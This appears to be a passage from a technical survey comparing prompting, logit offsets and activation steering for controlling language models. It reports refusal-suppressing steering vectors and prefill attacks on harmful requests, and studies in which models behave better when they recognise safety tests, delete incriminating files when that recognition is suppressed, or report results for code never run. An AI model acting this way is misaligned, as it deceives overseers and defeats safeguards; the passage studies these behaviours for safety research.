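A logit offset can raise an unlikely token directly. If the answer depends on one token with a probability of 0.01, an offset of 4.6 raises it to 50 percent in a single draft. A token with a probability of 0.0001 needs an offset of 9.2. The number of drafts needed grows in proportion to the answer's rarity, while the offset grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Choosing among n drafts can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so eight drafts add at most log 8, or about 2.1, to its log-probability. The offset still has to come from a model that favours the right token, but the target doesn't have to sample that token first.

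This limit doesn't apply to advice either, because advice changes what the target is likely to write. A model asked for a book review will almost never stop after ten words by chance, but it will if advised to.

Selecting after each step helps when the difficulty is spread over several steps. Suppose a solution has five steps and the target gets each one right with a probability of 0.4, so a full draft is right about 1 percent of the time. With eight proposals per step and a perfect scorer, each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and the whole solution 92 percent, using about as many tokens as eight full drafts. If one of the steps needs an idea that the target proposes with a probability of only 0.01, the chance of success falls below 8 percent.

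Real scorers make mistakes, and these do more damage when the right answer is rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a worst-case limit for any method that samples answers and scores them:

loss ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the target's answers, and C measures how poorly the target covers the good answers. If only one answer is wanted and the target gives it with probability p, C is 1/p. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the loss can be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many drafts the program collects. More drafts can increase the loss, because the program has more chances to find a bad answer that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues found that as the number of drafts grew, accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell.

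The same problem affects sentence-by-sentence search. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of selection on mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Their own method rates a proposed step by whether it is correct and how likely it is to lead to the right final answer, which is close to the step's soft value. It accepts good steps with high probability instead of always taking the best, builds five solutions this way, and takes a majority vote.

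| Method | Average accuracy (percent) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.9 | 587 |
| Majority vote among 25 answers | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| The same vote, weighted by the scorer | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Search that keeps the steps rated most correct | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 63.1 | 15,179 |

The strict search did worse than a single answer, partly because a step can be correct without making progress. A plain majority vote, which needs no scorer, recovered more than half of the best method's gain. However, these experiments don't show a small model steering a large one, because the 7B scorer was bigger than the 1.5B model that wrote the answers.

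### Cost and control

The table compares the work for a 500-token answer. Selection by step assumes ten steps of 50 tokens.

| Method | What the interface must allow | Requests to the target | Tokens the target writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Text | 1 | 500 |
| Advice on a first attempt | Text | 2 | 1,000 |
| Choice among eight drafts | Text | 8, all at once | 4,000 |
| Choice among eight proposals per step | Text, continuing a partial answer | 80, in ten rounds | 4,000 |
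| Fixed logit bias | Accepting a bias | 1 | 500 |
| Proxy-tuning, one token at a time | Probabilities or a bias, continuing a partial answer | 500 | 500 |

In the 2024 experiments, answering 1,000 GSM8K questions cost $1.22 with GPT-3.5 alone, $3.10 when the scorer chose among complete answers, and $12.46 when it chose sentence by sentence. The directly tuned model cost $28.30 because Azure charged more to run it. Drafts are relatively more expensive with a current reasoning model, because the target reasons again for each one and the provider bills for the reasoning tokens. Advice adds only its own length to the prompt, but Cohen and colleagues point out that steering through the prompt uses up context and can interfere with the task.

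Text gives the user coarser control than probabilities do. The target model may follow advice incorrectly or not at all, and advice has no equivalent of the strength α. A scorer can make fine distinctions, but only between the drafts it receives.

When the target model hides its reasoning, though, advice can affect that reasoning, whereas an offset applies only to the visible answer. The target receives the advice before it starts to reason, so the advice can change which method it tries or which rule it applies.

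## Does steering from inside control behaviour better than prompting?

Every commercial interface accepts instructions in the prompt, but users can almost never add a steering vector to a closed model's activations. If activation steering controlled behaviour much better than a good prompt, these users would have much less control than people with access to the activations. Researchers have compared activation steering with prompting far more often than with changes to the logits, so the comparison with prompting is the best-tested measure of what users of closed models lose.

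### The AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could get a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. It used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The steering methods learned each concept from up to 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The prompting method put an instruction about the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request.

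A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives more weight to low ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, as when a vector makes the model talk about the bridge and ignore the question.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations, scored 0.741, and LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.615. The best method designed for steering was ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction and scored 0.543. An ordinary steering vector, the difference between two average activations, scored 0.239. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, scored 0.165. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one,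 while ReFT-r1's fell slightly.

On this task, someone who could only prompt the model could do better than someone who fine-tuned its weights on 72 positive examples. More training data might have changed that result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend sparse autoencoders. They used labelled posts from Stack Exchange forums to find features that matched a topic, and steering with the best of these features came close to the LoRA score but still trailed prompting. They note that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting does well, but the result still counts here because people without weight access benefit from the training too.

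### Broad traits and exact wording

Activation steering does better when the target is less specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines 72 targets in personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. In personality, for example, a broad target is to express autonomy instead of dependency. A narrower one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored".

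They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used ratings like those in *AxBench* but on a scale from 0 to 4. One of the steering methods was RePS, which Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). RePS trains a vector to make answers with the concept more likely than answers without it. The table gives averages over the three models and three domains, calculated from the published scores.

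| Score (0 to 4) | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, the best steering method beat the plain prompt in seven of the nine combinations of model and domain. It beat the better of the two prompts in two and tied with it in one. These scores count relevance and fluency as well as the concept. On the concept rating alone, steering beat both prompts in six combinations, so it often expressed a broad trait more strongly but lost some relevance or fluency.

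The ordinary steering vector had little effect on exact wording. A direction associated with autonomy probably makes many related words more likely without favouring a particular one. Changing the logits has an advantage for controlling exact wording because it acts on particular tokens, such as the four hash signs that proxy-tuning led a model to write.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, found an even larger gap on simple format rules. They computed vectors from questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then applied them to new questions that lacked the instruction. On Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, prompting satisfied the rules in 90 to 96 percent of answers, while the best steering method for each model did so in 28 to 39 percent. Steering worked best for lowercase text. No steering method ever produced the required closing sentence,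 "Hope this helps!"

Prompts were also better at shortening the models' reasoning. On Llama, a prompt shortened the reasoning by 30 percent and lowered accuracy from 50.6 to 47.2 percent. The most effective vector shortened it by only 23 percent and lowered accuracy to 33.8 percent.

### Dispositions and knowledge

The kind of behaviour matters as well as the level of detail. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and tested each with 1,000 prompts. They computed each steering vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. The prompting baseline was a single line telling the model who it was, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

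| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

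Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift the model's general tendencies but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible because the name "Marie Curie" in a prompt gives the model something specific to draw on throughout the answer. But they steered only one layer, and a different layer might have worked better for public figures.

Steering's small lead on personality and misalignment also came with much less relevant and coherent responses. Across all the behaviours, relevance averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence averaged 49 and 88. On a combined score like the one in *AxBench*, steering would probably have scored below prompting in these two categories too.

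### Imitating a prompt from inside

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations by running the model twice over the same answer, with and without the prompt in the context, and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token. Suppose a prompt shifts the activations at four successive tokens by 0, 0, 4 and 0. A constant shift of 1 adds up to the same total, but it is too weak at the third token and unnecessarily disturbs the other three.

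Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a separate strength for each token from that token's activations:

h′ = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training sets the vector v, the weights w and the constant b. The main version minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. For personality traits and format rules, Heyman and Vandeputte trained mainly on coherent answers in which the prompt had worked, so PSR could in principle become more reliable than the prompt it imitates. They applied PSR at either one layer or all layers.

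The first test measured how strongly three models showed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. Because stronger steering makes text less coherent, the table compares the methods at the coherence level that prompting achieved.

| Trait score (0 to 100) | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, trained, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
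| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, trained, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at all layers beat prompting on every model, though only narrowly on the two Llamas. Varying the steering strength by token helped a lot when PSR steered one layer but made little difference when it steered all of them, perhaps because later layers move the effect to the tokens where it belongs.

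PSR also reversed the original result on the parts of *AxBench* where Heyman and Vandeputte tested it.

| *AxBench* score (0 to 2) at layer 20 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

PSR beats prompting by only 4 percent on the larger model. It leads by 19 percent on the smaller one, but its answers there were noticeably less relevant to the requests. PSR also had 72 training examples for each concept, while the prompt had none. *RealControlBench* is more recent and reports poor results for steering, but those results don't apply to PSR, the strongest method available, because it wasn't tested.

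On format instructions, the best form of activation steering beat prompting on two of four models but scored 14 points lower on Gemma 2 9B. Some of these instructions specify a quantity, such as the number of sections, which a single vector can't represent.

Someone with access to the activations can use both methods, though, so the fairest measure of what someone without access misses is the improvement from adding steering to a prompt.

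| Format instructions followed (percent) | Prompt | Prompt and one-layer PSR | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 83.2 | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 85.5 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 93.1 | −0.2 |

This version of PSR was trained to make the desired answers likely rather than to copy activations. It improved compliance by 7 to 24 points, so steering from inside can help considerably even where prompting alone works better than steering alone. The gain was smallest on the model that already followed the prompt best. Current commercial models probably follow format instructions better than any of these four, so they would have less room to improve.

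### Steering only the first token

Prompting also differs from ordinary activation steering in that the prompt is there before the answer begins, while steering usually intervenes at every token the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this continued intervention is one reason steering damages a model's abilities more than prompting does.

Their argument starts with the attention layers. For each earlier token j, an attention head computes a weight aⱼ and a value vⱼ, and its output is the weighted average of the values. Adding a prompt token p changes the output to

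(Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + aₚvₚ) / (Σⱼ aⱼ + aₚ)

Steering can produce the same output as adding a prompt token by changing the weight and value of an existing token. For example, if the last token has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and the prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6, then changing the last token's weight to 5 and its value to (2 × 1 + 3 × 6) / 5 = 4 has exactly the same effect. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists under fairly mild conditions.

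However, the weights depend on which later token is using the information, so a vector that matches the prompt exactly for one token may match it only approximately for another. Longer prompts are harder to match, and steering more tokens doesn't help. The proof covers a single attention head with the other activations held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model.

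The practical method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. In one example, a request for drug synthesis instructions, steering a single token made the model begin its answer with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering.

Zhu and Zhu tested one-token and five-token steering on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and writing the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or as plain text. They measured the models' remaining ability with exam questions or accuracy on the mathematics problems. These short interventions often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the models' ability.

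The experiments support the timing explanation but don't settle it. Steering fewer tokens also reduces total interference, and Zhu and Zhu don't establish whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the words they lead the model to write. In the mathematics tasks, the format of the final answer changed even after a long stretch of reasoning, which suggests that the opening words aren't the only cause. This may be an advantage over logit offsets, because later tokens can still draw on an altered activation, whereas a logit offset affects them only through the token it helped to choose. Liu and colleagues found that applying proxy-tuning to only the first few tokens wasn't enough.

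Prefix steering narrows the gap with prompting, but prompting still works better overall. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

### What steering offers beyond a prompt

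Even where prompting scores higher, activation steering may have other advantages, such as continuous control over strength. In the PSR experiments, turning up the one-layer version on Llama 3.1 8B raised the trait score from 74.7 to 98.8 when the researchers accepted a coherence score of 80. A single prompt has no such setting. But the useful range of strengths is limited. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that greater strength always made answers less relevant to the request, and Bas and Novak found that the trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened. None of these studies tested graded instructions such as "slightly" or "extremely", so they don't show how much finer the control is than careful wording. Methods that amplify a prompt's effect on the logits also have an adjustable strength.

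Steering takes up no space in the context, but this probably matters little for a single trait. Xu and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt often gave most of the benefit for the two less specific kinds of target, and that more examples could reduce control over exact wording. A more serious problem is that prompts are sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples, which leads Ostermann and colleagues to rate the evidence for prompting's reliability as mixed. Steering is also sensitive to the choice of layer, strength and training examples.

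The claim that steering resists contrary text has better support. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to suppress a concept in Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Attacks written into the prompt defeated instructions to avoid the concept, but the trained interventions remained effective. This matters more to a company whose users may try to override its instructions than to someone steering a model for their own use.

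The same persistence can be a drawback when the situation changes. Cai and colleagues tested whether models would ask for missing information and then use a software tool once they had it. With one steering method, Qwen3 8B made the right first decision in 42.0 percent of cases, compared with 40.5 percent with prompting. But it completed the follow-up in only 16.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.5 percent with prompting. A fixed vector may keep pushing the model to ask questions after it has the answer, whereas an instruction can include a condition for when to stop.

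Evidence is mixed on whether steering can produce behaviours that instructions don't. With steering, Bas and Novak raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, but their prompts were only one line long. Heyman and Vandeputte wrote more detailed prompts, which produced strong hallucinating, sycophantic and evil behaviour on average. Better evidence comes from abilities that are hard to request in words. On 280 mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B solved 228 without intervention, 222 with a prompt and 236 with the best vector. In 600 longer conversations involving tools, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 18 without intervention, 28 with a prompt and 42 with the best vector. These gains are small, and Llama still failed in 93 percent of the conversations with the best vector.

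### Logits against activations

Very few experiments compare activation steering directly with methods that change the logits. *AxBench*, *RealControlBench* and the evaluation by Xu and colleagues include no such methods. The main results of An and colleagues include no activation steering, and studies of proxy-tuning usually compare it with direct tuning. The literature therefore doesn't show whether a user with full logits could control a trait such as sycophancy as well as someone who can edit activations.

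The closest comparison is in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), which tests Future Probe Controlled Generation. This method guides the model's output with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's later behaviour. When limited to strengths that degraded the output by less than 10 percent, this method and activation steering had about equally strong effects. Activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases.

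The results also depended on the model. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, activation steering had a stronger effect than the probe-based method in three of six cases, but it broke almost every answer in the other three (refusal, prompt injection and wealth seeking). On Alibaba's QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger, though it failed in one case where the probe-based method worked. This suggests that good control doesn't always require editing activations. But probes normally read a model's activations, so an outsider couldn't use the probe-based method on a closed model either.

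## What can be done only with access to internals?

Activation steering and logit arithmetic coincide at the very end of the network, where adding a vector to the activations adds a fixed offset to the logits. At earlier layers, a steering vector can have effects that a fixed offset can't.

### Where the two methods coincide

Before computing the logits, a model rescales the activations from its last layer to a standard size, a step called normalisation. If h is the result and W is the output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token, the logits are z = Wh. Adding a steering vector v to h at strength α gives

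W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The term αWv doesn't depend on h, so it is the same in every context. It is a logit bias, like the one Cohen and colleagues learned from rewards.

Suppose h contains only two numbers, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "good", (−1, 0) for "bad" and (0, 1) for "the". Steering with v = (1, 0) at α = 1 then changes the logits by the same amounts in two different contexts.

| | "good" | "bad" | "the" |
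|---|---|---|---|
| Logits when h = (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| After steering | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Logits when h = (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| After steering | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Change in both contexts | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A logit bias is more flexible than a steering vector added after the final normalisation. Google's Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,304 numbers in each activation, so the vector can produce only some combinations of logit offsets, while a bias can set each token's offset separately. Editing the activations after this normalisation therefore has no advantage over editing the logits.

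That changes if the vector is added just before normalisation. A simplified normalisation scales every activation to a length of one, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8) and give the same logits. Adding (1, 0) beforehand raises the logit of "good" by 0.11 for the longer activation and by 0.36 for the shorter one. This effect is probably modest in real models. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from prompts, the change in rescaling affected the logits 6 to 16 percent as much as the direct change in the activations.

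When steering alters activations at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process them together with everything else in the context, so the effect may not be proportional to the steering strength. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview gives an example in which the model was searching a computer for login credentials. Steering away from an internal feature associated with unsafe code reduced the searching, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. By contrast, reversing the sign of a fixed logit offset always reverses the change in the logits.

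### Predicting which concepts will steer

Even at earlier layers, simple steering vectors seem to work best when they point towards particular output tokens. Billa tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) with the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer's activations, as if the network ended there. A prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" passes if "France" gets the highest score. The share of prompts that pass measures how closely the concept lines up with the output tokens at that layer.

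Billa compared 24 sets of prompts, each with a consistent template and two possible answers. For each set, Billa computed an ordinary steering vector towards one answer, applied it to prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. Across five models, a concept's best logit-lens score predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). On Llama 3.1 8B, the concept of continents scored 0.70, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 77 percentage points. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one point.

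A low score doesn't mean the model lacks the information. On geography questions, a small trained network recovered the right answer from Gemma 2 2B's activations every time, while the logit lens recovered it only 28 percent of the time. Billa concludes that the information is present in a form that adding an average difference can't use, though more elaborate methods might.

The correlation depends on comparing similar tasks. Across five more varied sets of prompts, it was only 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The success measure is the probability of a single next token, so it also favours concepts that line up with output tokens. Unlike the factual concepts, refusal could be steered with a simple vector in the middle of the network. Logit arithmetic may therefore be a reasonable substitute when steering a one-word fact, but a poorer one when steering a disposition that later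 layers have to turn into many different words.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

Prompts also change activations, but there is almost certainly no prompt that would put a closed model into the same internal state as a steering vector would. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input; here the inputs are prompts and the outputs are activations.

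Intuitively, prompts can't produce every possible activation because prompts are countable, while activations can vary continuously. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is still a finite number. This alone doesn't prove that a steering vector produces activations no prompt can reach, since researchers compute the vector from the model's own activations.

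The proof fixes the original prompt and a candidate replacement, then considers the squared distance between the steered activation and the candidate's natural one:

g(Θ) = ‖r_candidate(Θ) − r_steered(Θ)‖²

Θ stands for all the model's weights, and g is zero only if the activations match. Mishra and colleagues assume that the functions inside the network are analytic, which means that near every point they equal an infinite polynomial (their Taylor series). An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of negligible size. For example, x² − 2 is zero at just two points, and the probability that a random x is one of them is zero. So if g is nonzero for even one setting of the weights, the probability of a match is zero when the weights are drawn at random from an ordinary continuous distribution. Since there are finitely many candidate prompts, the probability that any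 of them matches is also zero.

Mishra and colleagues extend their result to trained models using an earlier theorem, which shows that different prompts still give different activations after a finite amount of ordinary training. They also cover steering vectors computed as a difference of averages, provided that each average includes at least two prompts. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would almost surely diverge at the next. This is consistent with Zhu and Zhu's result for a single attention head.

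Mishra and colleagues tested small chat models from three families (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They used ten prompts with a steering vector that suppresses refusal and ten with one that produces an evil persona. An algorithm called SipIt tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduced the recorded activation, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. The tokens whose activations came closest usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

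SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama began to comply, as the steered model did, but its activations moved further from the steered model's as the number of examples grew.

That experiment also shows that the theorem matters less for behaviour than it first appears to, because different activations can lead to the same text. A vector a billion times weaker than usual would still produce activations that no prompt matches, but it would almost never change a word. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. The theorem also ignores rounding in real computers, although their experiments gave similar results on a model with four-bit weights.

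The next experiment compared steering to a one-word prefill, "Here", on 572 harmful requests. The table shows how often the answer contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Answers without a refusal (percent) | No intervention | Prefill | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

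Matching phrases is a crude test, since an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless to the person asking. By this test, a one-word prefill did nearly as much as steering on the two ordinary Llama models. The model in the last row had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. This training stopped the prefill completely but not the steering vector. A cleverer prompt might still have worked, so the gap may not hold for other text.

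### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals often study an open model as a surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well this works using 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. They measured each model's preference between the two answers and how much that preference changed when they deleted a sentence.

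The r² calculated for each pair of models is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's values explains. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Median r² on BoolQ | Preference between answers | Effect of deleting text |
|---|---|---|
| Open models against closed ones | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All eleven models | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All models, only questions with the answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
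| All models, only questions with the answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| All models, deleting single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |

An r² of 0.67 reduces the typical error in predicting the closed model's preference by 42 percent, compared with always guessing the average. For the effect of a deletion, the r² is 0.40 and the reduction is only 23 percent. The models therefore agree much better on the answer than on which parts of the passage support it. However, much of their agreement on the answer comes from both models telling true statements from false ones. When the comparison covers only one kind of answer, that agreement falls to about the same level as their agreement on the supporting parts.

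Deleting the same text moved the final activations of different open models by similar amounts (a median r² of 0.84), but how far the movement pointed towards one answer or the other was much less consistent across models (0.20). This suggests that open models may be a poor guide to how a closed model's activations will respond. The evidence is indirect, because Chlenski and colleagues deleted text rather than adding steering vectors.

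A logit correction learned on open models can fail on a closed one. Suppose that an open pair of models learns to lower the score of "yes" when a passage mentions an exception, and this offset is added to the closed model's logits. If the closed model had already accounted for the exception, the offset will count it twice. If the pair responds to a different sentence, the offset will appear in the wrong contexts. Good average scores on the open model wouldn't reveal either problem, so a developer needs to check the correction on the closed model.

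In Billa's experiments, the logit-lens scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer well on Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A small open model may therefore be good enough for deciding which concepts to try, even if it can't supply the right correction. Chlenski and colleagues found that a surrogate is more trustworthy when it relies heavily on a single sentence. On the third of questions where Qwen2.5 14B did this most, it picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, against 47 percent on the rest.

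### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Models often detect that they are in a safety test, and they may behave better for that reason. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside testers at Apollo Research said they couldn't rule out that this partly explained its low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Developers can investigate this with activation steering, by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse.

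Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on the safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes such an experiment. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said in more than 80 percent of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved.

The researchers then steered against 14 directions that seemed related to this recognition. They computed some from pairs of sentences. In one pair, one sentence described an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it talking with a user. Other directions came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

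Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9 percent with the most effective directions, but most directions gave between 0 and 5 percent. Ten random directions from the autoencoder produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model behave badly. Even the highest rate was below the 11 percent measured for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

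With steering, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some but not all of the model's good behaviour. It acknowledged that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning, or that the steering directions might have mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour.

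The 2026 results are harder to interpret. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview cooperated more with misuse when Anthropic steered it away from recognising tests, but this had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In June, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos 5 with 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. Only one of three directions clearly reduced such mentions and increased misbehaviour. It came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Five control directions came from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Their effects on misbehaviour were comparable or smaller, so steering itself might have caused at least part of the increase. Anthropic also warned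 that the direction for testing versus conversation may make the model friendlier, which could make it more compliant for unrelated reasons.

In the Mythos 5 transcripts that steering changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. This pattern would be hard to find from answers alone. Anthropic interprets it to mean that recognising a test may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

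The latest models give developers more reason to examine internals. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour so far were modest. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described reading activations instead of steering them, using a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to describe activations in words. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported test results for a program it had never run, and the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was inventing them. Such descriptions can be wrong. On Mythos 5, three measures of whether the model recognised that it was being tested (this method, simpler probes and direct questions to the model) correlated only weakly with one another.

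### Would a prompt or a logit offset do as well?

An alternative is to rewrite a test to look more realistic, which works to some extent. Mythos 5 was least likely to recognise that it was being tested when the tests were based on real coding sessions, but these tests were still distinguishable from actual use on two of Anthropic's three measures.

Anthropic also compared prompts with steering on a related problem, the model's awareness that a grader is scoring its work in training. Steering against this awareness reduced habits that graders seemed to reward, such as flagging minor choices as judgement calls and announcing that the model had followed instructions. Making the training prompts look more like real use reduced the same habits but lowered the internal signs of grader awareness only modestly. A prompt can therefore reduce these habits without removing their suspected cause, which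 is enough for a user who only wants fewer such remarks but not for a developer who wants to know why the model makes them.

Logit offsets have a similar limitation. A negative bias on words such as "test" and "scenario" would stop the model from mentioning its suspicions but might not remove them. In one of the Sonnet 4.5 scenarios, the model didn't mention a test even without steering, yet steering against the testing direction led it to delete incriminating files.

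In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic compared two models' logits with the formula O'Brien and Lewis used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the target, and either Claude Sonnet 4 or an earlier version from training replaced the weak model. Amplifying the difference between the logits made the model say more often, and earlier in its answer, that it was in a test. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only with amplification, so its logits contained signs that it recognized the test that its ordinary text hadn't shown. An outsider couldn't repeat this on Claude, because the calculation needs both models' logits.

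The same formula is less useful for suppressing test recognition. Setting α = −1 gives Sonnet 4 exactly, and values between −1 and 0 move Sonnet 4.5 towards Sonnet 4 in every respect. If misbehaviour rose, the cause might be Sonnet 4's weaker safety training rather than reduced test recognition.

A better candidate would be an offset that uses as prompts the two sentences from which Anthropic computed its testing direction. The program would subtract the target's logits under the testing sentence from those under the conversation sentence. Because the steering vector comes from the same sentences, the offset might reproduce much of the vector's effect. Researchers could compare the two on an open model. For a closed model, they would need the target's logits under both prompts, including those for its hidden reasoning.

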